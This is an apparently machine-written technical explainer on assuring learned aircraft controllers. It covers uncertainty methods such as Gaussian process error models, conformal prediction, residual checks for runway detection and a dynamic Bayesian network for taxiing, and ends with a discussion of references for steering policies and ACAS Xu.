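# Assuring reinforcement learning controllers with uncertainty methods built for supervised regression

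## Assurance, uncertainty and learned controllers: the basic ideas

Before an aircraft or a delivery robot goes into service, its makers have to show a regulator, or whoever else is responsible for the risk, that it will do its job safely. Engineers call this assurance. When part of the machine is a neural network, the difficulty of assurance depends heavily on how the network was trained.

An unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway might use a network to estimate, from a wing-mounted camera's picture, the distance in metres between its nose wheel and the runway centreline. The estimate is a single number, negative if the aircraft is to the left. Checking this network is fairly straightforward. An engineer subtracts the true distance from the estimate for each of a few thousand pictures, and so learns roughly how large the errors tend to be and how they vary with the weather.

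Now suppose that a second network steers the aircraft. It receives the aircraft's position and heading and outputs a command, say three degrees to the left. Nobody has a table of correct steering commands to compare it with. Two degrees might have worked just as well, or five degrees followed by a correction. Whether the command was good depends on what happens over the next several seconds, including the commands that follow it. The command also moves the aircraft, which changes the next camera images. Engineers often train such a network by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters based on a score for the results. The resulting steering rule is called a policy.

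Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, studied the first network in a flight simulator. A conventional controller steered their aircraft, so the second network is hypothetical, but learned controllers for aircraft do exist. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that fly an aircraft along a path, and Tran, Pham and Alam (2024), in *Towards Greener Airport Surface Operations*, trained a taxiing agent that recommends speeds to the pilot but does not steer.

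### Assurance properties, measures and cases

Asaadi and colleagues define assurance as justified confidence that a system or component has the dependability attributes it needs, such as reliability. The international standard that *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) cites has a similar definition, and adds that a claim puts limits on the values of some property and on the uncertainty about whether the values stay within those limits. For example, "The aircraft keeps within 2 m of the centreline, with at most a one in a thousand chance of failing to" is a claim, while "The aircraft keeps near the centreline" is too vague to be one.

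The quantity or statement that one wants to hold is the assurance property. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, gave the taxiing aircraft a property named AssuredTaxi:

|CTE| < 2 m

Cross-track error (CTE) is the true sideways distance from the centreline. The assurance measure for the property |CTE| < 2 m is the probability that it holds, Pr(|CTE| < 2 m). Industrial partners got the performance objectives from working pilots. An assurance measure can also be a probability distribution. For the camera network alone, the property is its accuracy and the measure is the distribution of its error. A wider distribution means less assurance.

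Some properties already contain a probability. For example, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) requires a simulated delivery vehicle to have a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching its goal before its energy runs out. This statement is either true or false of a given vehicle, so its measure, as defined in the 2020 paper by Asaadi and colleagues, would be 1 or 0. An engineer who has watched a few hundred runs still doesn't know which, because the runs give only an estimate of the probability.

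An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. The top claim might be that an aircraft can taxi safely on certain runways in daylight. Narrower claims, such as one about the error of the aircraft's camera network, support the top claim, and test results support the narrower claims. The argument has to explain why each result is relevant to the claim above it, because even an accurate measurement doesn't help if it was made on a runway the claim doesn't cover.

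### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty can be aleatoric, which means it comes from chance, or epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Whether the next toss will be heads or tails is aleatoric uncertainty, and studying the coin for longer won't reduce it. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic, and looking the word up removes it. The two kinds can occur together. A forecaster who is quite sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent is still uncertain whether it will rain, and one who guesses 20 per cent from very little data is also unsure of the probability itself.

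On the runway, uncertainty about gusts of wind comes mostly from chance, while uncertainty about how the camera network performs in fog comes from ignorance if its training pictures all show clear weather. An engineer can run more tests to learn how the network copes with fog, but testing won't reduce the gusts, so handling them takes a safety margin or a better controller.

The boundary depends partly on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that what counts as irreducible noise in one model may have structure in a richer one. For example, a gust is random to a controller without a wind sensor, but a sensor ahead of the aircraft makes part of it predictable.

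The usual textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data would remove, has a more serious flaw for the present purpose. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disproves it with a small example. One can take observations at two places. At the first, every label is a fair coin flip. At the second, every label equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance and never changes. All the training data come from the first place, and the task is to predict a label at the second. The uncertainty about that label is one bit, and it is all epistemic, since anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the label. More observations from the first place, however many, would not reduce it, but one observation from the second would remove it.

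Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. If a small share η of the data comes from elsewhere, the second part eventually shrinks, but the number of observations needed grows in proportion to 1/η.

A controller has this problem because it works well. A policy that keeps the aircraft close to the centreline produces hours of records from that region and almost nothing about its behaviour 5 m out. A few dozen runs that start 5 m out would help far more than another hundred hours of ordinary taxiing.

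Calibration is a separate property, meaning that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70 per cent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. For a network that predicts an interval, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish average coverage over all inputs (marginal coverage) from coverage for each particular input (conditional coverage), and the gap between them can be large. Suppose that 90 per cent of the camera's pictures are clear and 10 per cent foggy, and that the intervals contain the true value in 99 per cent of the clear cases but only 59 per cent of the foggy ones. Average coverage is then 95 per cent, which seems adequate, but the aircraft is at risk whenever there is fog.

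### Reinforcement learning in symbols

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of time steps. At step t the system is in a state s, which holds everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For the taxiing aircraft, the state is its position, heading and speed, and perhaps the wind. The controller takes an action a, here a steering command, and the system moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). This transition probability represents the physics of the aircraft and the weather, and usually nobody can write it down exactly. The controller also receives a reward R, a single number, with the new state.

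*Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* has a good example of a reward. At each instant the aircraft earns points for being close to where it should be. Nine errors enter the sum, three in rates of rotation, three in angles and three in position, and each contributes

k₁ · exp(−k₂ · |error|)

which is largest when the error is zero. The weight k₁ is 0.5 for each position coordinate, 0.2 for each angle and 0.1 for each rate, so perfect tracking earns 2.4 points. A second term takes points away for commands near the limits of the actuators and for abrupt changes of command. There is a fair amount of human judgement in such a formula. For the heading error, for instance, the designers used the direction in which the aircraft travels and ignored the direction in which its nose points, because in a crosswind it may have to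 fly slightly sideways to stay on its path. Nowhere does the formula contain the correct command.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Many policies put all the probability on one action, so that the same input always produces the same command. A real controller rarely has access to the full state and has to act on what its sensors supply. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards:

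Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

Two more quantities complete the set. The state value Vπ(s) is the return one can expect from state s if the controller follows policy π:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

The action value Qπ(s, a) is the return one can expect after taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

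Qπ(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

Both are averages, so they can be high even if the aircraft leaves the runway on a rare run. They also depend on the policy, so changing the policy changes the values even if the aircraft and runway stay the same.

### A score in place of an answer

In supervised learning, the training data are pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct output. Training minimizes the gap between the network's output h(x) and y, usually measured by the squared error (y − h(x))². When y is a continuous quantity such as a distance, the task is called regression. In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich compare reinforcement learning to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. The bars on the screen show how good the reception is at the current spot, but not where the best spot is or which way to walk.

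Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning in two ways. Supervised learning assumes that the inputs come from a fixed distribution, whereas a reinforcement learner produces its own data by choosing what to try. The reinforcement learner also only has to find the best choice, x*, and doesn't need to predict the result of every possible choice. One could define its error as the regret, R(x*) − R(x), which is the reward missed by choosing x instead of x*. But computing the regret requires knowing x*, which is what the learner is trying to find.

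An option is the best only relative to the others, so nobody can recognise it without looking at them, whereas a person searching a phone book for Adam Smith recognises the name on seeing it. One can always turn a supervised problem into a reinforcement learning problem by treating a small error as a large reward, but Barto and Dietterich conclude that the reverse is not possible in general.

This means an assurance case cannot use the simple subtraction that worked for the camera network. Imrie and colleagues similarly argue, from an engineering perspective, that it is hard to say what "safe" means for a single action in a single state, so one has to judge whole sequences. Still, the assurance case needs to show that the aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline, which a simulator can measure no matter who or what is steering. It seldom needs to show that each action was the best one.

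### Learning, frozen and offline

People often run together three different things when they talk about a controller and reinforcement learning.

A policy that keeps learning in service may end up with different parameters from those the regulator approved. Asaadi and colleagues noted in a 2020 paper that such changes can invalidate an accepted assurance case. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, wants separate assurance methods for "learned" AI, which is static, and "learning" AI, which is dynamic. In its view, quoted by Urban Air Mobility News, assurance of a learned system can take place during design and validation. But a learning system may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile, according to *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

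Engineers may instead train a policy by reinforcement learning, typically in a simulator, and then freeze its parameters before it enters service. In the FAA's terms, the policy is learned AI, like the camera network.

Engineers may also train a policy from logged data without letting it try actions itself, which is called offline reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) lists work that uses this method to choose which runways an airport should operate, since trial and error on live traffic would be unacceptable. After training, engineers can freeze the policy or let it keep learning.

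The word "offline" causes much of the confusion because it has two meanings. For a supervised network, "trained offline" means that training ended before the network went into use. In reinforcement learning, "offline" means that the learner trained on existing data it had no part in collecting. A policy that learned by trial and error in a simulator and was then frozen is offline in the first sense but online in the second.

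The main case here is a frozen policy, which does not learn in service. It still poses difficulties because it has no list of right actions, its results unfold over many steps, and it influences which situations it meets.

### The open question

Asaadi and colleagues modelled the camera network's error with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts both how large an error is likely to be and how far to trust that prediction. The model learns from known errors, which can be calculated only where the true value is available. They expected the approach to extend to components trained offline by supervised learning, for regression or classification, where there is a reference value to compare the output with. They left reinforcement learning as "an avenue for further research". The question of whether the approach extends to reinforcement learning is older than the paper's date suggests,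 because their 2020 paper already builds on this work. The 2020 paper moved from the network to the whole aircraft, but a conventional controller still did the steering, so the question stayed open.

The supervised case comes first because it shows what the reference value contributes. An engineer with a frozen policy must then decide what counts as correct without a reference value, estimate how uncertain the long-run outcome is, and test the policy by running it. The next problem is that old evidence may no longer apply once a new policy visits different states. Monitoring follows, once the controller is in operation. The assurance case comes last because it draws on all the other steps.

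## How supervised regression is assured against a known reference

The camera network on the taxiing aircraft has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, and nobody can tell whether it works by reading them. But its output is a measurement in metres, so an engineer can check it like any other instrument. Asaadi and colleagues therefore treat the network as a sensor and describe it in measurement terms. Accuracy is how close the estimate comes to the true value, also called the reference value or ground truth. Stability is how little the error drifts over a sequence of pictures, and robustness is how little the estimate varies when the input is abnormal. Precision normally means the scatter of repeated readings, but it isn't useful here because a network with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same picture. They measured accuracy but not stability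 or robustness.

Pictures were recorded while a simulated aircraft taxied, sometimes under software control and sometimes with a person at the joystick. The simulator supplied the true distance from the centreline for each picture. Comparing the trained network's estimates with these distances gave a list of errors, which the rest of the method uses.

The simplest thing to do with it is to count how many errors are too large. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis from a project with the helicopter maker Leonardo, calls the result the exceedance rate:

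exceedance rate = (number of cases with |error| > τ) / (number of cases)

where τ is the largest error that is still safe. If 12 of 4,000 test pictures have errors above 1 m, the rate is 0.3 per cent. Dalla Corte prefers this to the usual average error because a network can do very well on average and very badly on one stretch of runway. The rate is an average too, but an engineer can compute it separately for fog or for dusk and see where the large errors gather. To read it as a probability of failure, one has to assume that the test pictures represent the conditions of use and have accurate labels. One also has to assume that the relation between picture and distance doesn't change over time, and that an error above τ really amounts to a failure.

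### An error model for each picture

A single rate gives every picture the same chance of a bad error. Asaadi and colleagues wanted a figure for the particular picture in front of the aircraft, so they fitted a Gaussian process to the errors. It is a probability distribution over functions, in this case over all the ways in which the error might depend on the picture. Before it has any data, the expected error is zero everywhere. A covariance function then sets how closely the errors on two pictures x and x′ are related. They chose the squared exponential, whose usual form is

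k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

Here s is the typical size of an error before we see any data, and ℓ is the distance over which errors stay related. Errors should be similar for similar pictures and unrelated for very different ones.

Similarity is hard to judge from pixels because each picture consists of 216,000 numbers (360 × 200 pixels in three colours). Asaadi and colleagues instead used the features from the camera network's first fully connected layer, which comes after the layers that process the image. They compressed these features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then used a clustering method to choose a varied sample of pictures for training the Gaussian process.

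Let X be the pictures in that sample and E their known errors. For a new picture x′, the predicted error has a normal distribution with

mean: μ(x′) = K(x′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ E

variance: σ²(x′) = K(x′, x′) − K(x′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x′)

where each K is a table of covariances between the pictures in its brackets. The paper prints the variance without the factor K(x′, X) in front of the inverse. The standard formula, which *Statistical Machine Learning Gaussian Processes* gives, includes it. Without the factor one would have to subtract a list of 600 numbers from a single number, so the slip is presumably only in the printing.

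Suppose there is only one known picture, the network's error on it was 0.4 m, s is 0.6 m, and the new picture has a correlation of ρ with the known one. The formulas then reduce to a mean of 0.4ρ and a standard deviation of 0.6 · √(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.9, the predicted error is 0.36 m, give or take 0.26 m. With ρ = 0.1, it is 0.04 m, give or take 0.60 m, which is almost the same as the prediction with no data. For an identical picture, the standard deviation is zero, which is reasonable because a frozen network would repeat its error exactly.

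The errors E appear in the mean but not in the variance, so the standard deviation measures how unfamiliar a picture is. It doesn't directly measure how erratic the camera network was on similar pictures. The errors influence it only if the engineer uses them to choose s and ℓ. The standard deviation can therefore be much too small on a familiar-looking stretch of runway where the errors vary widely. Asaadi and colleagues also warn that two markedly different pictures may have similar features, and that the compression may discard a feature with a large effect on the error.

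Once the mean and standard deviation are available, the assurance measure follows from the normal distribution. Suppose that for some picture the predicted error has a mean of 0.3 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and that errors under 1 m are acceptable. Then

Pr(|error| < 1) = Φ((1 − 0.3)/0.5) − Φ((−1 − 0.3)/0.5) = Φ(1.4) − Φ(−2.6) ≈ 0.919 − 0.005 ≈ 0.91

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Nearly all the risk is on one side, because the network tends to read 0.3 m too high on such pictures. An engineer who subtracted the 0.3 m from the output would raise the probability to about 0.95.

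### How well the error model worked

Asaadi and colleagues trained the camera network on pictures taken at noon in clear weather. They then ran it on 5,600 pictures from clear and overcast noons, and trained the Gaussian process on 600 of these and the network's errors on them. The Gaussian process therefore learned from errors on overcast pictures, although the camera network had never trained on such pictures. They tested on other pictures from clear and overcast noons, and on pictures from a foggy noon and from 6 pm on a clear evening. Neither model had trained on pictures from those last two conditions.

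On the noon pictures, 68 per cent of the actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean and 91 per cent within two. For a normal distribution the shares should be about 68 and 95 per cent, and they concluded that the model was reasonably accurate in its training environment. That is fair for most of the errors, but 9 per cent fell outside two standard deviations, nearly twice the expected share, and assurance depends mostly on these large errors. A good match at one standard deviation and a poor one at two suggests that the real errors have fatter tails than a normal distribution, in which case a probability such as the 0.91 in the example above would be somewhat unreliable too. The 91 per cent is also an average over pictures from conditions covered by the Gaussian process's training data, so it doesn't indicate what the share would be in fog.

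An average can hide stretches of poor predictions, as it did for one run in clear weather. For about the first 350 pictures, the predicted standard deviation was abnormally large, yet some of the actual errors still fell outside the two-standard-deviation band. The predictions were then good until about picture 1,200. Asaadi and colleagues suspected that their 600 pictures included too few like those at the start of the run. It is somewhat reassuring that the model's uncertainty was high where its predictions were bad, though it was not high enough.

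The predicted standard deviations were noticeably higher in fog and at 6 pm than at noon. Asaadi and colleagues took this as a sign that neither the camera network nor the Gaussian process could be trusted in those conditions. They proposed using such a rise as a warning in service, which makes the error model a candidate runtime monitor.

### Intervals that need no normal distribution

Split conformal prediction is a way to put an interval around a model's output without assuming that the errors are normal. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out as follows. The engineer trains the network on one part of the data and keeps n other labelled cases for calibration. The engineer then computes the size of the error on each calibration case, sorts these from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

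k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where α is the share of misses one is willing to accept and the brackets mean rounding up. If that error is q, the interval for a new picture runs from the estimate minus q to the estimate plus q.

With 99 calibration errors and a target of 90 per cent, k is 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 m, every new estimate gets an interval of ±0.8 m.

The proof ranks the error on the new picture together with the 99 others. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). It lies inside the interval when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of exactly 90 per cent. The proof does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the network, so a bad network gets the same coverage but with wider intervals.

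High targets need a lot of data. For a miss rate of one in a thousand, the engineer needs at least 999 calibration errors. With exactly 999, the interval has to be as wide as the largest of them. With fewer than 999, k is larger than n, and only an infinitely wide interval has the guarantee.

The guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as over pictures. An engineer has only one calibration set, and the coverage it gives may be above or below the target. For independent cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of this coverage. With 99 calibration errors and a 90 per cent target, it is a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a true coverage of 85 per cent would not be unusual. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) recommend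 about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically keeps the coverage between 88 and 92 per cent.

Averaging over pictures is the bigger problem for safety, because the guarantee can hold even if the intervals miss on every foggy picture, provided fog is rare enough. Ideally, coverage would be 90 per cent for each individual input, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. An engineer can calibrate separately for clear and foggy pictures to get a guarantee for each group, but each group then needs a full calibration set.

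Another improvement is to let the width of the interval vary. Angelopoulos and Bates divide each error by an estimate of the model's uncertainty on that input, then rank the ratios in the same way. The Gaussian process could supply that estimate. The engineer would compute |error − μ(x)| / σ(x) for fresh calibration pictures, and the ranking would show how many standard deviations the band should extend from its centre. Judging by the 91 per cent, 95 per cent coverage would take more than two. The intervals would then be narrow on familiar pictures and wide on strange ones, and the average coverage would no longer depend on assuming a normal distribution.

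Exchangeability is still an assumption, and camera data often break it. Successive frames of one taxi run look alike and have similar errors, so 99 frames from one run are worth far less than 99 separate cases. It's safer to treat a whole run as one case and record its largest error. Ninety-nine such runs would support an interval for the largest error of the next run, provided that the next run resembles the others. (Conformal methods for a changing policy, where this proviso fails, belong with the reuse of old evidence.)

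Aircraft makers have begun to try these methods. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, most of them at Airbus, applied conformal prediction to networks that draw a box around the runway in an aerial picture (*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, 2025). Their method adjusts the box to meet a risk level the user chooses.

### A landing system with predicted uncertainties

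A network can also learn to output its own uncertainty. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, a project of Stanford University and an Airbus subsidiary, trained networks to find the four corners of a runway in a picture taken during the approach. From the corners and the known dimensions of the runway, a computer can work out where the aircraft is and which way it is pointing. For each coordinate of each corner the network outputs a position μ and a standard deviation σ. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which for a true position y is, apart from a constant,

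(y − μ)² / 2σ² + log σ

A large σ makes the first term smaller, but the second term grows with σ, so claiming great uncertainty about everything doesn't pay. Over many similar pictures, the best σ² is the average squared error. The labels thus serve twice, to correct the positions and to correct the stated uncertainties. (The paper prints the logarithm with twice this weight. Taken literally, that would make the best σ about 30 per cent too small.)

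They had 10,093 pictures for training and 1,261 for validation. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. They also checked the uncertainties of the smallest network, which had an error of 0.8 pixels. These were well calibrated but slightly overconfident, and widening every σ by about 20 per cent would have calibrated them fully on the validation pictures. The stated uncertainty should also be small, a quality known as sharpness, because a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but of little help. Here the typical standard deviation was about 1 pixel.

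All of these figures come from pictures like those the network trained on. On an unfamiliar picture, the network may output a badly wrong position with a tiny σ, and neither the likelihood training nor the calibration check would catch this. Valentin and colleagues therefore added a check that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. The check finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners, and calculates where the corners should appear from there. It then divides each gap between the calculated and predicted corner positions by the stated σ, and adds up the squares.

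Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation account for six, leaving two degrees of freedom. If the errors are normal with the stated σ, the sum of squared residuals, measured in units of σ, follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 9.2 in only 1 per cent of such cases. A sum above 9.2 is therefore grounds for rejecting the whole set of corners.

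In one picture, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No position of the aircraft would make a runway of the known length look like that, so the sum came out far too large. Valentin and colleagues then added the same 184 m fault to the predictions for all the validation pictures, and the resulting sums were clearly separate from those without the fault. They tested no other size of fault in this way, and smaller faults would be harder to separate.

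The check can miss correlated errors. If all the corners are wrong in the same direction by the same amount, they still form a possible runway, seen from a slightly different place. When the errors are perfectly correlated, the check detects nothing. It also depends on calibration. Widening every σ by 20 per cent divides the sum by 1.44, which lets more faults through. The paper's own formula therefore implies that slight underconfidence makes the check less sensitive, although the paper recommends it as a way to keep the check sensitive.

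*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) separates monitors that estimate uncertainty from monitors that check whether outputs are consistent, and notes that consistency checks tend to be application-specific and to need expert knowledge. The runway check is mainly a consistency check, although it uses the stated uncertainties as weights. It doesn't need the aircraft's true position because it uses the runway's dimensions as a reference instead.

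### From the camera network to the whole aircraft

An accurate camera network doesn't keep the aircraft on the runway by itself. If a gust pushes the aircraft 2.5 m off the centreline, the network may estimate that distance perfectly while the aircraft exceeds its 2 m limit. The error model does give some information about the aircraft's position at a single moment, since the true distance is the estimate minus the error. With an estimate of 1.5 m and the error from the earlier example (mean 0.3 m, standard deviation 0.5 m), the true distance has a mean of 1.2 m and a probability of about 0.95 of being under 2 m. But this covers only the present moment, and a warning has to come before the aircraft leaves the runway.

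In their 2020 paper, Asaadi and colleagues therefore modelled the whole aircraft with a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables repeated for each time step. Arrows show the direct influences between variables, and each variable has a table of probabilities. The true distance from the centreline has nine states, seven inside the 2 m limits and one beyond each limit. The estimated distance has six states, and the estimated heading error has three. A yes-or-no variable records whether the current picture is an outlier.

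The true distance at one step depends on the true distance at the step before, because a heavy aircraft can't jump sideways. It also depends on the previous estimates of distance and heading, because the steering controller acted on them. The rest of the information comes from the current picture and the outlier flag. Asaadi and colleagues used simulated runs to estimate the probabilities linking one step to the next. The Gaussian process was too slow for images, so they used 280 decision trees instead to link picture and distance. They built the model with about 37,000 pictures.

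The assurance measure for the aircraft, Pr(|CTE| < 2 m), is the sum of the probabilities of the seven inner states. In the scenario described in detail, it was about 95 per cent. The model also forecasts about 2 seconds ahead, in steps of a third of a second. This horizon is based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2 m line. With no new pictures to correct it, the forecast should become less certain with each step.

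Asaadi and colleagues, with their industrial partners, decided that the assurance claim fails when the model gives a probability of at least 30 per cent that the aircraft is outside the limits. They chose this threshold by engineering judgement, weighing the danger of leaving the runway against the nuisance of stopping too often. On the real platform, the measure led to a command to continue, slow down or stop.

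They tested the model in conditions that had not been used to develop it or the camera networks. In the table below, sensitivity is the share of moments truly inside the limits that the method classified as inside. Specificity is the share of moments truly outside the limits that it classified as outside. "Camera" means treating the camera network's estimate as correct, and "model" means the dynamic Bayesian network with the 30 per cent rule.

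| Camera network trained in | Tested in | Sensitivity, camera | Sensitivity, model | Specificity, camera | Specificity, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 0.85 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 0.83 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 0.87 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
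| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 1 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the overcast test at 12:15 pm, the camera estimate revealed only 1 per cent of the cases in which the aircraft was more than 2 m off, while the model caught 99 per cent. But the model also raised a false alarm in a fifth of the moments when the aircraft was within that limit. Cloud can't fully explain the camera estimate's failure, because the estimate also missed four fifths of the violations under a clear sky at 11:45 am. Asaadi and colleagues suspect a bias in the estimates under those conditions. The model missed a fifth of the violations in the 11:45 am test, which is a lot for a safety function.

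The table supports the alarm rule better than the probabilities. Sensitivity and specificity depend only on which side of 30 per cent each probability falls, so they don't show whether the aircraft is inside the limits on 95 per cent of the occasions when the model gives a 95 per cent probability of that. Testing this would take a calibration check like the one on the landing system.

Combinations that never occurred in the simulated runs also pose a difficulty, because the model then spreads its probability evenly over the nine states. Two of those states are outside the limits, so the probability of a violation is 22 per cent. This is below the 30 per cent threshold, so a lack of data would not by itself stop the aircraft, although Asaadi and colleagues regard the even spread as an advantage in unfamiliar situations.

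These problems arise even with a conventional controller and a camera network trained on labelled pictures, because the network is inside a control loop. An error of half a metre on one picture does little harm, but the same error on every picture for ten seconds steers the aircraft half a metre to one side, so the order of the errors matters as well as their size. The probabilities that link one time step to the next also depend on the controller, because they describe where the aircraft goes after the controller has reacted to an estimate. An engineer who replaced that controller with a learned policy would have to collect new runs and fill in the tables again, even if the camera network stayed the same.

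### What the method relies on

The methods for the camera network on its own share five conditions.

1. **A reference value for each input.** Every test picture comes with a true distance, from the simulator or from a survey. There is no such entry for a steering command.
2. **An error for each output.** The engineer can score each estimate by itself and at once, in metres, whatever the network outputs on the next picture.
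3. **Test inputs that do not depend on the model.** The same recorded pictures can test any number of camera networks. Once the network's output influences the steering, a different network leads the aircraft to different pictures.
4. **A fixed model.** The errors describe the network that produced them, so retraining it means computing them again. A frozen policy satisfies this condition, while a policy that goes on learning does not.
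5. **Exchangeable data.** The next picture has to be like the calibration pictures in every way that affects the error. The conformal guarantee needs this explicitly, and the exceedance rate needs something similar. A Gaussian process can make do with less, but then its predictions depend on the choice of covariance function.

A camera network can satisfy all five and still be hard to assure, for example because the labels may be wrong. Random label noise is fairly harmless in testing, since it usually makes the measured errors larger than the real ones. If the real errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 m and the labels add independent noise of 0.1 m, the measured standard deviation is 0.32 m. A constant label error is worse because testing can miss it. If a survey puts the centreline 0.2 m too far to the left, the network learns that offset from its training labels. The test labels contain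 the same offset, so it cancels when they are subtracted from the network's estimates. The measured error can then be close to zero while the aircraft taxis 0.2 m off the real line.

The other gap appears after approval. In service the true distance is usually unknown, which is why the aircraft needs the camera network. The engineer has to rely on an error model built from earlier data, or on a check against something else that is known, such as the shape of the runway. To find out whether the errors have grown since the tests, someone has to measure them again at the runway from time to time with a better instrument.

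## Choosing what counts as correct when no right action is given

Suppose a learned policy steers the taxiing aircraft and a maintenance vehicle is directly ahead. The policy's output ranges from −1 for a full left turn to +1 for a full right turn, with 0 for straight ahead. Both full turns are correct, but to compute a list of errors like the one for the camera network, an engineer has to pick one of them as the reference, say +1. A policy that turns fully left then has an error of 2, the largest possible, although it passes the vehicle safely, while a policy that outputs 0.1 and hits the vehicle has an error of only 0.9.

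Collecting more reference actions makes squared error a worse measure of correctness. Suppose half of a group of pilots turn left to avoid a collision and half turn right, with the two turns coded as ±1. An output of +1 has a squared error of 0 against one half and 4 against the other, which averages 2. An output of 0, which flies straight into the collision, has a squared error of 1 against every pilot and therefore gets the best score. A normal distribution fitted to the pilots' commands would peak at 0, and the interval 0 ± 1 would contain both correct commands and everything between them.

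If the engineer accepts either turn as correct, a policy that alternates between left and right every half second will pass at every step and still drive into the vehicle, because a left turn only works if the next few commands continue it. In most states, nobody could write down the set of good commands either. With a crosswind, a wet surface and a bend 50 m ahead, a pilot can name a sensible command but can hardly say which is best.

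Engineers have five main substitutes for the missing label: an expert's action, a trusted controller's action, the reward, the optimal value, and the outcome of a whole run.

An expert's action is the easiest standard to understand. The engineer shows a pilot recorded situations, asks for a command in each, and measures the gap between the pilot's command and the policy's. This takes pilots' time, and the situations have to include the ones the policy gets into, which a good pilot may seldom meet. A large gap can be harmless and a small one dangerous, as the parked vehicle shows, and the measure also penalizes a policy that is better than the pilot. It is still useful for finding runs to look at. If ten pilots would all brake and the policy accelerates, someone should watch the rest of that run.

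### A trusted controller as the reference

Sometimes a trusted controller exists and the network only has to reproduce it. The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) start from a version whose designers had fully modelled an encounter using states, actions, transition probabilities and costs. The state has seven variables, including the distance to the intruder, the speeds of both aircraft and the previous advice. The five actions are "clear of conflict", which means no turn, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to either side.

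With a complete model, a computer can work out the best action by dynamic programming. In its simplest form, the method starts with rough scores for every action in every state and keeps replacing each score by

Q(s, a) ← E[R + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted best score available in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. When the scores stop changing, the highest score in each state marks the best action, provided that the model is right.

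The resulting table covers 120 million states and takes up more than 2 GB even after heavy thinning, which is too much for certified avionics. Julian and colleagues trained a network to predict the scores, and it takes up only 2.4 MB. This is again supervised regression, because every input has a reference value. The list of inputs is finite, so an engineer can compute the error for every one.

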